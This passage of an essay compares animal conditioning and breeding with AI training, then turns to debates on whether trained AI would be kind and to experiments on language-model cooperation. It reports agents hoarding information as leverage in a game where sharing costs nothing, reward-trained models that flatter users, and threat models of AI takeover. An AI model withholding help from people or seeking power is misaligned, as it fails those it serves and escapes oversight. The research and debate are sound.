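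In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978) reproduced the problem in the laboratory by training rats to fetch ball-bearings and drop them down a hole for food or water. Many of the rats were slow to let go of the balls and often tried to chew them first. After four experiments with the same rats, Boakes and colleagues explained the behaviour as a competition between two relationships, one between the ball and the reward and the other between dropping the ball and the reward.

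Pigeons show how strong the first relationship can be. If a disc lights up shortly before grain arrives, a pigeon will start to peck the disc, even though the grain comes whether or not it pecks. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams arranged for a peck to cancel the grain. Many of their pigeons kept pecking and lost much of the grain.

Pavlov's account still has to explain why animals respond to the signal in the way they do. One suggestion, stimulus substitution, is that the signal takes the place of the food. Another is that it sets off the behaviour a species uses to search for food or handle it before eating. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, compared these with a third idea, from Skinner, who had fed pigeons at regular intervals whatever they did. The pigeons developed odd rituals, and Skinner suggested that each bird repeated what it happened to be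 doing when food arrived.

The pigeons that Timberlake and Lucas observed mostly did similar things, whereas Skinner's account predicts that different birds should develop different rituals. They approached the wall that held the food hopper, stepped from side to side, scratched, and bumped the wall with their breasts. Much of this does not look like eating. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour came from the pigeons' natural ways of finding food. The same explanation fits one of the Brelands' exhibits, in which a chicken only had to stand on a platform for about fifteen seconds. More than half of the chickens scratched vigorously at the platform while they waited, so the Brelands added music and advertised a dancing chicken.

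Conditioning theory therefore needed amending, but the Brelands' cases did not refute it. *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (Burgos, 2015) gives an account of misbehaviour in which operant and classical conditioning change a network's connections by the same rule. If that is right, drift does not require a separate instinct that interrupts learning. Timberlake (2001) recommends that researchers begin with what an animal does in its own surroundings. He describes Niko Tinbergen's digger wasps, which memorise the landmarks around a new burrow as they leave to hunt. The wasp needs this learning to find its way back, but the learning is part of a system that evolved for provisioning young.

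If the Pavlovian explanation is correct, some of the Brelands' trouble came from the training signal, because the procedure rewarded the animals for delivering the coin but also taught them to expect food from it. Bias is still needed to explain why, when expecting food, a pig roots and a raccoon washes. A trainer could try to reduce the drift by changing the procedure, for instance by using an object that looks less like food, but would have to know the species to choose one.

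### Breeding foxes for tameness

Conditioning works on the biases an animal already has, whereas breeding can change the biases the next generation starts with. The best-known demonstration began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and later ran the project, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

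Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from a commercial fur farm. Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it. At maturity, the researchers graded the foxes on how they had behaved towards people. They bred only the tamest, usually no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and limited their other contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

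By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for human contact that the researchers had to add a new top grade. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

To test whether foxes learn tameness from their mothers, the researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers of a different temperament and transplanted embryos between tame and less tame females. From these experiments and from crosses, they estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes respond to a person.

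A standard formula from animal breeding shows how quickly such strict selection can work. Each generation, the average changes by *h*² × *S*, where *h*² is the heritable share of the variation and *S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females about 1.40, so *S* is about 1.73. If all of the 35% can be inherited in this way, the average rises by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After five generations, the average fox would be as tame as the top 0.1% of the original population. This is only a rough guide, since the researchers graded foxes in a few classes and selection usually uses up some of the variation.

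Breeding foxes for tameness also seems to have improved their ability to follow human gestures, though nobody had selected for that skill. In *Social cognitive evolution in captive foxes is a by-product of experimental domestication* (2005), Hare, Plyusnina and colleagues hid food and used gestures such as pointing to show fox kits where it was. Kits from the tame line used the gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a control line not bred for tameness. Hare and his colleagues concluded that the skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression.

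Breeding may have given the foxes a new capacity to understand pointing, or fear may have kept ordinary foxes from using a capacity they already had. In the second case, breeding changed only what the foxes attended to when a person was nearby. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the bred foxes with the control foxes, because a fox could perform badly either because it is nervous or because it doesn't understand pointing.

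The experiment did not begin with wild animals. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs from these farms show friendly foxes with white patches on their coats. Popular accounts often say that selection for tameness alone produced such patches, along with floppy ears and other features of domestic animals. Lord and colleagues argue that at least some of these features were there before Belyaev began. (Trut and two colleagues have since disputed how similar the Canadian foxes were.)

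This criticism mainly concerns the foxes' appearance. It does not challenge the large change in behaviour during the experiment or the difference between the tame and control lines. But it means Belyaev may have selected from a population in which some genes for friendliness were already fairly common. Selection can only favour variation that exists or arises by mutation, so the same selection rule might have taken much longer with wild foxes.

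### Puppies that follow a pointing finger

Dogs and wolves allow a more direct comparison of inheritance with experience. In *Cooperative communication with humans evolved to emerge early in domestic dogs*, Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. People had cared for the wolf puppies almost around the clock since soon after birth, feeding them by hand and sleeping beside them. The dog puppies had stayed with their mothers and littermates and had spent much less time with people.

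In one test, a person hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed to that bowl or placed a small block beside it. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 consistently chose the correct bowl, while none of 26 wolf puppies did reliably better than guessing. The two species did equally well in tests of memory and self-control, so the wolves were not simply slower learners. Dog puppies were also 30 times as likely to approach a stranger.

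The wolf puppies had more of the relevant experience and still made less use of people, so an inherited bias is the most likely explanation. That bias could affect attention rather than understanding, since a puppy that pays little attention to a stranger will miss what the stranger is pointing at. *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues* (Udell, Dorey and Wynne, 2008) reported that adult wolves raised by people could follow pointing, sometimes better than dogs, so wolves evidently have the capacity under some conditions. The dog puppies also came from a programme that breeds assistance dogs, and may have been unusually responsive to people.

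Bray, Gnanadesikan and colleagues (2021), in *Early-emerging and highly heritable sensitivity to human communication in dogs*, tested 375 retriever puppies from the same programme at eight weeks old, before they went to live with human families. The puppies followed pointing well above chance and showed no sign of learning to do so during the test. By comparing relatives, the researchers estimated that genes account for 43% of the variation in how well puppies follow pointing, and a similar share of the variation in how long they look at a person's face.

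The 43% heritability figure describes variation within one population, here a group of retrievers with similar upbringings, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference between dogs and wolves is genetic. Because the trait is partly heritable, breeders could still change it by choosing which of these dogs have puppies.

A puppy that follows a pointing finger gets food and gives up nothing, so the task isn't a social dilemma. These experiments show that breeding can change how readily an animal uses help from people. They provide no direct evidence that breeding makes an animal give up a reward for someone else's benefit. Pack dogs have difficulty pulling a rope together, which suggests that friendliness towards people does not extend to every kind of cooperation.

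### What machine learning suggests about conditioning

The success of neural networks is a reason not to generalize from the pigs and the puppies to the conclusion that rewards can only refine what evolution supplies. In *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that this success supports a modest form of associationism, the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience.

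His argument starts from supervised learning, in which a system produces an answer, compares it with a correct one and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Researchers have found ways to turn very different problems into this form. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and the correct answer is the piece that actually comes next. An image generator learns to predict the random noise added to a picture. A game-playing program learns to predict how well a position will turn out, using later positions and the final result as targets.

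Associationists had long claimed that one gradual, error-correcting process could explain learning in many areas, and Rothschild regards these AI systems as a proof of concept for that claim. Rescorla observed that his model of classical conditioning is almost identical to a rule for training simple neural networks. From the 1980s on, critics argued that such a process was too weak to produce language or structured reasoning. Rothschild thinks this argument has nearly collapsed, since networks trained this way now produce both.

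The animal cases therefore can't show that learning from errors is inherently limited to a few natural behaviours. A pig's difficulty with coins may come from what pigs bring to the task. A new neural network has no history of rooting for food, and Rothschild points out that it begins with almost no information about the tasks it will learn. (Whether training a network resembles conditioning more than breeding is a separate dispute.)

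Rothschild does not claim that learning works without biases. Image recognition owes much to the design of convolutional networks, and language models owe much to the design of the transformer. General-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from data on moving objects alone unless researchers add special scaffolding. He also says his claim about people depends on whether AI systems are useful models of human learning, a question he leaves to experiments.

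He also argues that a common learning mechanism is compatible with biases that differ from one subject to another. As one way to combine them, he cites a proposal by Celia Heyes, Nick Chater and Dominic Dwyer that evolution has mostly specialised perception, attention, motivation and movement, while leaving the central learning process general. Instinctive drift fits this proposal well, because a pig could use a general process to learn that the coin predicts food, and then root the coin because that is how pigs respond to food.

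Garcia's rats fit it less easily. Miller measured their learning in several other ways, including how long they stayed near where the spout had been and how they reacted when he put the sweet solution directly into their mouths. The same pattern appeared each time, so Domjan concluded that the bias lies in which associations rats form, not in how they act on them. If he is right, even an error-correcting process that works across many tasks can be strongly biased toward learning some associations over others.

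## The dispute over whether training would make an AI kind

Most of the cooperation described so far benefited the agents that took part. Kindness here means a disposition to help others get what they want, for the sake of those others, so a kind agent would help even someone who could not return the help or punish a refusal. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether training would produce that disposition, and much of their disagreement is about inductive bias.

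Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that training probably would not make an AI kind. He first describes the hopeful view he rejects, in which a young AI develops among other agents and is rewarded for treating them well and penalised for crossing them. Perhaps only a few kinds of mind do well under those conditions, and one of the common kinds adopts kindness as a goal. Humans seem to support this view, since people who care about nobody else have not taken over the population, apparently because others recognise them and avoid dealing with them.

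Soares tentatively attributes parts of this view to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and supporters of shard theory, the idea that a learner's values form piece by piece from whatever gets rewarded in particular situations.

### Why Soares doubts that kindness is a common result

Kindness survived among our ancestors because kind people had more children, presumably since others trusted and allied with them. Soares points out that an agent could gain trust and allies in other ways, such as building up a record of honesty, letting its partners inspect its reasoning, or merging completely with an ally.

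This premise is well supported in simple games. Two Q-learners that play Pavlov cooperate indefinitely because each would punish a defection, although neither gains anything from the other's score. An experiment could test whether the premise holds in richer settings by rewarding agents for cooperating and then pairing them with someone who can't affect their rewards. Agents that had only learnt to be good partners should stop helping, at least once they recognised the difference. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* objected to "presumably" in Soares's account because kindness, or parts of it, may be what made the alliances possible. The commenter called for experiments to settle the matter.

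Even agents that earn trust by adopting some of their partners' goals can differ in how fully they adopt them, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they watch for. Soares argues that in humans, these details depend on our ancestors' surroundings and on brains made of slow neurons with little energy to spare. The details would differ in a very different mind, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. Power corrupts people in ways we have learnt to guard against, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would know to look for it.

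We could test this by training many systems under different conditions and checking whether they end up with similar concern for others. The orchard experiments give Soares some support, since selection produced a simple reward network in Cleanup and a more complicated one in Harvest, but they used tiny networks and only two games.

Soares's next premise is that two minds with different architectures can respond very differently to the same rewards. He offers empathy only as an example. People may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. That design would be economical, because other people's minds are similar to our own, and it would make empathy easy, since imagining someone else's pain could set off something like one's own. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, or may model people in a completely different format from the one it uses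 for itself. The premise is a claim about inductive bias, which researchers could examine by measuring how far a network's internal representations of itself and of others overlap, then changing the overlap to see whether its treatment of others changes.

The last premise is that an AI might start out kind and then reason its way out of kindness. For example, it might treat people well when it thinks about a particular person but recommend ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory in general. When it notices the conflict, it may decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with something that wins allies equally well. Or it may notice that it is kind only to people it can see, which it could resolve by extending its kindness to everyone or by dropping it. Soares grants that each of these stories is unlikely on its own, but argues that small differences in how a mind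 resolves its conflicts can lead to large differences in what it does.

This premise is the hardest to test, because it concerns an AI that can thoroughly revise itself, and any safe experiment would use a weaker one. Researchers could still have a model resolve conflicts among its own guidelines, train a copy on the result, and repeat this many times. If the copies kept drifting away from concern for people, or drifted in a different direction on each run, Soares's worry would look more serious.

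The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, restates the case in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* It compares traits such as curiosity and kindness to swimming. A submarine gets through the water without swimming, and an AI could likewise solve the problems that these traits solved for us without having them. The page also suggests that humans became kind in part because our ancestors lived in tribes where they had limited ability to deceive each other or keep track of who was related to whom. We can see why these limits might matter, since the easiest way for a bad liar to seem caring may be to care, and someone who can't tell cousins from strangers may do best by helping whoever is nearby.

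*If Anyone Builds It* adds that even a second run of primate evolution might not produce kindness again. Nobody can run that experiment, but other species provide partial evidence. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* argued that niceness appears often and reliably in nature, so "contingent" would have been a better word than "unnatural" in the title. Rats that return favours and flycatchers that help their neighbours suggest that evolution has produced helpful behaviour more than once, but they don't show how often it produces concern for others that goes beyond reciprocity.

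### Whether developers could aim at kindness

In the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, a commenter who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory agreed that niceness will not appear by default. The commenter also agreed that trying to repeat the selection pressures that produced it in humans would be hopeless, because nearly all the possible outcomes are bad, but thought repeating them was unnecessary. In the commenter's view, evolution produced human kindness by building certain machinery into the brain, and once researchers understand that machinery, they can try to build something that works similarly.

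On this view, Soares's point about empathy is a design requirement: if caring about others depends on modelling them with the same circuits as oneself, developers should build systems that share those circuits. The commenter thought AI systems might do this even without being designed to, since sharing circuits is an easy shortcut and machine learning tends to find those. The hard part would be getting an AI to care about other agents for their own sake at all, whether or not the details matched everyday human niceness.

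The commenter also partly answered the argument about reflection. An agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid changes it expects to weaken its altruism. The dangerous period comes earlier, when the agent has picked up some altruism but doesn't yet want to preserve it. The commenter agreed that preserving a value through that period would not be easy.

How precisely developers have to aim also depends on which concepts a learner finds easy. John Wentworth uses the term natural abstraction for a concept that many different minds would form because it summarises the world well. A sphere is a plausible example. If niceness were a natural abstraction, very different learners would tend to arrive at the same idea of it, and the details Soares lists would matter less. In the same discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, Wentworth wrote that niceness and cooperation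 are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but that he would not be highly confident. He also agreed with Soares that the human versions might be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds. He considers this an empirical question and hopes researchers will answer it before anyone builds an AI far beyond human ability.

Another proposal in the comments was that, instead of learning everything people value, an AI could aim to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want in future. A learner biased towards simple goals might acquire this simpler goal more reliably. The objection was that the easiest way to make people more able might be to change them drastically, and the goal would not protect their current values. The proposal's author replied that a powerful AI would find it easier to improve itself and act on people's behalf than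 to change them.

### How much kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, replied to Soares differently, by disputing the confident claim that an AI would have no kindness at all. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want, and thought humanity as a whole would spend far more than a millionth.

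A very small share of an AI's resources could be enough for people to survive. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light. If an AI controlled all of that light and set aside a millionth of it for people, they would have about two thousand times what Earth receives now.

Christiano argues that kindness on this scale takes too few resources for selection or training to remove it. Whether a mind has it therefore depends mostly on that mind's idiosyncrasies and inductive biases, and humans are the only example available. He also argues that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so we didn't pick this trait just because we happen to have it, as we would have if we asked whether an AI would like art.

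If we start by treating every possible frequency of kindness among minds as equally likely, and then observe one mind that is kind, a standard rule of probability gives a two-thirds chance that the next one is kind. But the rule applies only if humans and AI systems are like draws from the same pool, which Soares would deny.

Yudkowsky listed about ten contingent features that helped make humans kind, such as the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to model others, and certain religious and moral beliefs. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look more likely in other minds, because they will have their own lists.

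The disagreement depends on whether the features that produce kindness add up and whether they are independent. Suppose that ten independent features each add some kindness, and that the amount each adds varies from one kind of mind to another with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The total averages 10 with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so a mind with no kindness would be more than three standard deviations below average. If kindness instead requires all ten features, and each has an even chance of occurring, only one kind of mind in 1,024 would be kind. Christiano thinks the features add up. He is probably right that a missing one would not remove all kindness, but the features may not be independent, and a system that isn't a social primate could lack most of them at once.

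AI systems have features of their own that might replace the ones that made humans kind. Christiano mentions that developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and that being kind to people earns rewards during training. He found one opposing argument compelling, which is that evolution shaped humans while they were not clever enough to see when kindness was a disadvantage, whereas developers will continue to train AI systems as they get smarter. He agreed that long training on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it. Experiments could test both ideas by removing suspected causes of kindness one at a time and by varying how much of a disadvantage kindness is.

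Soares answered that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" can mean too many things. An AI could grant people's wishes literally and leave them to ruin themselves, or satisfy a baby's present desires and never let the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would try to teach it the value of friendship, which is not the same as giving it what it wants. And an agent that cares slightly about something can still devote no resources to it if there is always a similar use for them that it prefers.

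The way people treat animals complicates both sides' arguments. People spend money on protecting animals but much more on farming them, so they can show weaker creatures a little kindness while also doing them great harm.

### Steven Byrnes on innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might behave, thinks human kindness starts from particular innate drives. In a reply to *Niceness is unnatural*, he wrote that most people are born with drives that give rise to social instincts, some related to niceness. He said he was spending about 80% of his time trying to work out how they function. He hopes for a science that could predict what goals an AI would develop from a given set of drives and a given upbringing.

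In an AI trained by reinforcement, the reward function serves the same function as such drives. If the rewards don't reflect others' welfare, good company during training would not be enough to make the AI kind. Byrnes called simply installing the human drives in an AI "almost definitely a very bad plan". They may depend on having a human body and growing up at human speed in a family. Developers who understood the drives could instead adapt them or find a different method that leads to a similar result.

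Alternatively, people may absorb kindness from their culture. In an exchange about how humans imitate each other, a critic of Byrnes drew on Celia Heyes's theory that many human mental skills are products of culture. Infants might pick up assumptions that everyone around them shares, such as that hidden objects still exist, without being rewarded. If they pick up prosocial behaviour in the same way, it might not need a special drive.

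Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist even when they have never seen another animal. He also thought kindness could not be a background assumption like this belief about objects, because people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest, and so choose to be kind each time they are. They also choose to imitate others, either because someone has shown them how to get something they already wanted or because they admire the person. The second motive is itself a social instinct. The critic largely conceded, but still thought early imitation might shape the drives themselves.

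The button game from the inequity-aversion experiments fits Byrnes's account, since only agents with a guilt penalty in their reward shared their spare apples. But the selfish agents had nobody to imitate, so the game can't distinguish his theory from the cultural one. A better test would let agents watch others help, give them no reward for helping, and measure whether they later helped when they had to give something up to do so.

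Language models seem to be the best reason to doubt that an AI needs such drives. Pretraining makes a model reproduce human writing, including that of kind people, without first having to admire anyone. Byrnes's argument applies more clearly to systems that acquire their motives from rewards. A language model trained further with rewards is somewhere in between, and how much of the imitated behaviour survives when the rewards favour something else is an open empirical question.

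### Which process training resembles

Both sides often argue by comparing AI training with something that shapes living things. Neural networks are trained mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps that follow the slope of the error.

| Process | What changes | Who or what sets the criterion | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | A whole life |
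| Selective breeding | Genomes | A breeder | A whole animal, once a generation |
| Conditioning | An animal's habits | A trainer, within the limits of what the animal finds rewarding | Single acts |
| Gradient descent | A network's parameters | A developer, through data and rewards | Each predicted word, or each scored attempt at a task |

The comparison between AI training and natural selection usually supports pessimism. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI trained for one thing may also end up wanting another. But *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims. The first, that people trade reproduction off against other values, is fairly uncontroversial. The second, that AI systems will not by default share much with humanity out of niceness, is more disputed, and someone can accept the first without accepting it.

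Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejects comparing AI training to evolution because evolution shapes a brain that then does its own learning. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes more than a billion in twenty years, while evolution makes one change per generation. Nearly all of that learning disappears when the person dies, apart from what culture passes on. The brain also learns from pleasures, pains and failed predictions, not from reproductive fitness. Pope adds that modern people each learnt from scratch in the modern environment, rather than being ancient people moved into it, so their use of contraception doesn't show what happens when a single trained system meets new conditions.

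If Pope is right, evolution is poor evidence for either side. We could learn little from human indifference to genetic fitness about whether an AI will ignore its training, or from the evolution of human kindness about whether training produces kindness. One reply to Pope is that the danger comes from the abilities a system has at human level or above, such as reflecting on its goals and deceiving people, however it acquired them.

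*The Selfish Machine* draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same difference. Natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, so the essay treats whether an AI evolved that way as a crucial question and warns against assuming that it will share our flaws. There is one less reason to expect hostility from an AI that didn't evolve that way, but it could still be indifferent to people.

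Selective breeding seems closer to training in one important respect, because people choose what to select for. Developers choose the text and rewards, as breeders choose the surroundings and parents. Dogs are a fairly encouraging case, since most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the tame foxes show how quickly such a change can happen. Gradient descent also has two advantages over breeding. It adjusts every parameter towards the desired behaviour without needing a helpful mutation to arise. And a language model can represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion" in detail, whereas a genome has no obvious way to store it. That second advantage is one of capacity, however, and a model may represent what people want without being disposed to provide it.

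The main objection to the breeding comparison is that no breeder has tested whether a dog stays good-natured when its circumstances change drastically. Human desires for rich food and sex served reproduction well among hunter-gatherers, who had few ways to satisfy them, but less well once technology provided many more. Even a devoted dog, if it had superhuman intelligence, might decide to replace its owners with more attentive ones. An AI that behaves well as an assistant might likewise find better ways to get what it wants if it had the power to act without human permission.

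Experiments can only partly establish how far good behaviour survives such a shift. Researchers can gradually give a system more freedom, or they can stage a false opportunity to seize power, which a capable system might recognise as false. Neither test reproduces a real opportunity. Gradual tests would still be informative if behaviour got steadily worse as freedom increased, though good results would be less conclusive.

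Like gradient descent, conditioning and other learning within a lifetime make many small changes to one individual. But an animal inherits what it finds rewarding. People can enjoy cruelty and benefit from lying, and parents can't remove those rewards. Developers can write a reward function that leaves those rewards out, and could in principle reward better conduct than any human manages.

Developers have less control than this suggests, because they can only reward what they can measure. A company that rewards a model for pleasing its users may get one that flatters them and agrees with their delusions. Developers who write the whole reward also face Byrnes's problem, because they have to supply whatever innate drives supply in people.

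None of these comparisons would have led us to expect emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. People's personalities don't usually change so much after a few rewards. Emergent misalignment may be peculiar to gradient descent, in which case only experiments on neural networks would reveal it.

Natural selection could act on AI systems after training if they build successors that compete for resources. Suppose kind systems use a fraction *s* of their resources to help people, and multiply more slowly than selfish ones by the same fraction. After *n* generations, the ratio of kind to selfish systems is (1 − *s*)^*n* times its starting value. The ratio takes about 693,000 generations to halve if *s* is a millionth, as in Christiano's example, and about 69 if *s* is 1%. Competition would favour systems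 that cared less about people, but systems that could make and enforce agreements with each other might end it before much kindness was lost.

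## Tests of ability and willingness in language models

When a present-day language model fails to cooperate, researchers can check whether it was able to, though nobody can yet test how a far more powerful AI would treat people. Yadav and colleagues designed a game to make this check. An agent loses nothing by helping in the game, so one that understands the rules and follows its instructions has no reason to refuse.

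### A game in which helping is free

Ten agents, all running the same language model, play 20 rounds as employees of an imaginary company. At the start, 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and departmental budgets, are divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks, all without limit or charge. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

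The instructions tell every agent to cooperate with the others to maximise the group's total revenue. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, and sending information to others does not change its revenue. No agent gains by refusing to help, so the game is not a social dilemma.

The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204, slightly more than the estimate, because agents accumulate pieces over time and have to ask for fewer.

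Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each. A low total could mean that the agents refused to share, or that they forgot to ask for pieces or submit their work. To separate these explanations, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time.

When the researchers automated requests, the system asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so they took a low total as a sign of unwillingness to share. When they automated replies, every request got a truthful answer and no agent could withhold anything, so a low total indicated a lack of skill at asking and submitting. The table gives the results for four models as percentages of the program's total.

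| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (willingness) | Replies automated (skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 fits the researchers' account well. Its agents came close to the maximum when their requests were always answered, so they knew how to ask and submit. Automating their requests made almost no difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in every condition. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when every request succeeded, so its agents lacked skill.

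### What automated requests measure

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. With nothing automated, its agents answered 94.6% of requests, so they seem willing to share. When the system made the requests for them, the total fell by about two thirds. Removing one possible source of error should have left the total unchanged or raised it, so the automation must have changed the agents' behaviour in some other way.

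Part of the answer is in the paper's appendix. When requests were automated, o3-mini's agents still answered 76.5% of them, but submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they already held all four pieces. They submitted 95.4% of such tasks when nothing was automated, and all of them when replies were automated. Agents must submit tasks themselves in both automated conditions, so the willingness score depends on their skill at submitting as well as their willingness to share information.

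The number of messages may have caused the problem. The published averages imply roughly 800 messages in a run with automated requests, compared with about 450 in an ordinary run. With more to read, o3-mini's agents could have lost track of what they had finished. Unanswered requests also reduce task completion disproportionately, because a task needs all its pieces. If an agent needs four pieces and each arrives with probability 0.765, all four arrive only about 34% of the time, although the system asks again in the next round.

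The response rates are uncertain. When the paper compares shorter and longer games, it repeats o3-mini's 20-round total of 102.8 tasks but gives a response rate of 70.5% instead of 94.6%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1-mini are 15.8% and 77.0%. Either the two tables define the rate differently or one contains an error. If the lower figures are right, o3-mini was less helpful to begin with, but automated requests still cut its output by two thirds.

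Yadav and colleagues also conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They found a correlation of 0.16 between the models' totals and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. But they tested only eight models, so the 95% interval, calculated with Fisher's z-transformation, runs from about −0.61 to 0.78. The data are therefore consistent with more capable models doing considerably worse or considerably better. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.2 on each side would take about 100 models. The totals also mix skill with sharing, so even a precise correlation would not show how capability affects willingness.

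The paper takes its title from a comparison of o3 with o3-mini, a weaker model that finished three times as many tasks. But the two models scored almost the same as each other when requests were automated, and again when replies were. The test meant to explain the gap therefore shows no real difference between them in willingness or skill.

### Agents that bargain when nothing is for sale

In each round, every agent also wrote a private note about its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, which leaves agents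 waiting for each other if several do the same.

The notes support the view that o3's agents held information back deliberately. They aren't conclusive, since "leverage" can just mean "use", and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a note may be a rationalisation of a choice rather than its cause. The notes also can't show where the habit of bargaining came from. It could come from pretraining text about business and negotiation, or from rewards later in training.

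The same search is evidence against a deliberate strategy in o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes contained these phrases, even though the runs those notes came from averaged just 27 finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues still include o3-mini among the models whose failures they call deliberate.

The researchers then tried three changes to the game. They spelled out the best policy in the instructions, paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they sent, or hid other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's own past notes. The table shows the average number of tasks finished.

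| Model | Original game | Explicit policy | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. This is consistent with its agents having been reluctant to share, but about half of the gain may have come from agents submitting finished tasks they would otherwise not have submitted. The proportion of requests they answered rose from 60% to 69%, while the proportion of finished tasks they submitted rose from 45% to 77%. As a rough guide, if a task needs four independent replies, the first change multiplies output by (0.686/0.601)⁴, or about 1.7. The second multiplies it by another 1.7, and together they account for the whole gain.

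The other results only partly match the diagnosis. If o3-mini's problem were unwillingness, the bonus should have helped it most, but the bonus helped least. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers also classed as unwilling, doubled its output when told the best policy and gained less from the bonus. Hiding information from Claude Sonnet 4 reduced its average by 15%, perhaps because its agents had used the public information to coordinate. However, its results varied a lot between runs.

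None of the three changes altered the models' parameters, so capacity can't have limited o3 to 34 tasks. The agents only read about the bonus and did not learn from receiving it, so it wasn't a training signal. The experiment shows that a disposition can depend on how the prompt describes the situation, but not whether that disposition came from the models' inductive biases or from their training data and rewards.

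### Similar skill and very different rates of cooperation

Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents help when they lose nothing by helping. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including many in which a player gives up some payoff by cooperating. Each prompt gave the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the moves so far. The options were labelled with neutral letters so that a model would not choose "cooperate" because of the word.

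The models scored similarly in games that mostly reward coordination, from 0.62 to 0.85. Their average cooperation rates in social dilemmas and related games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the paper's detailed results, these rates are averages over ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although one of its figures labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people who play the prisoner's dilemma once.

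The table shows how four of the models responded to their partners' last move, and what they did in the tenth and final round.

| Model | Average cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

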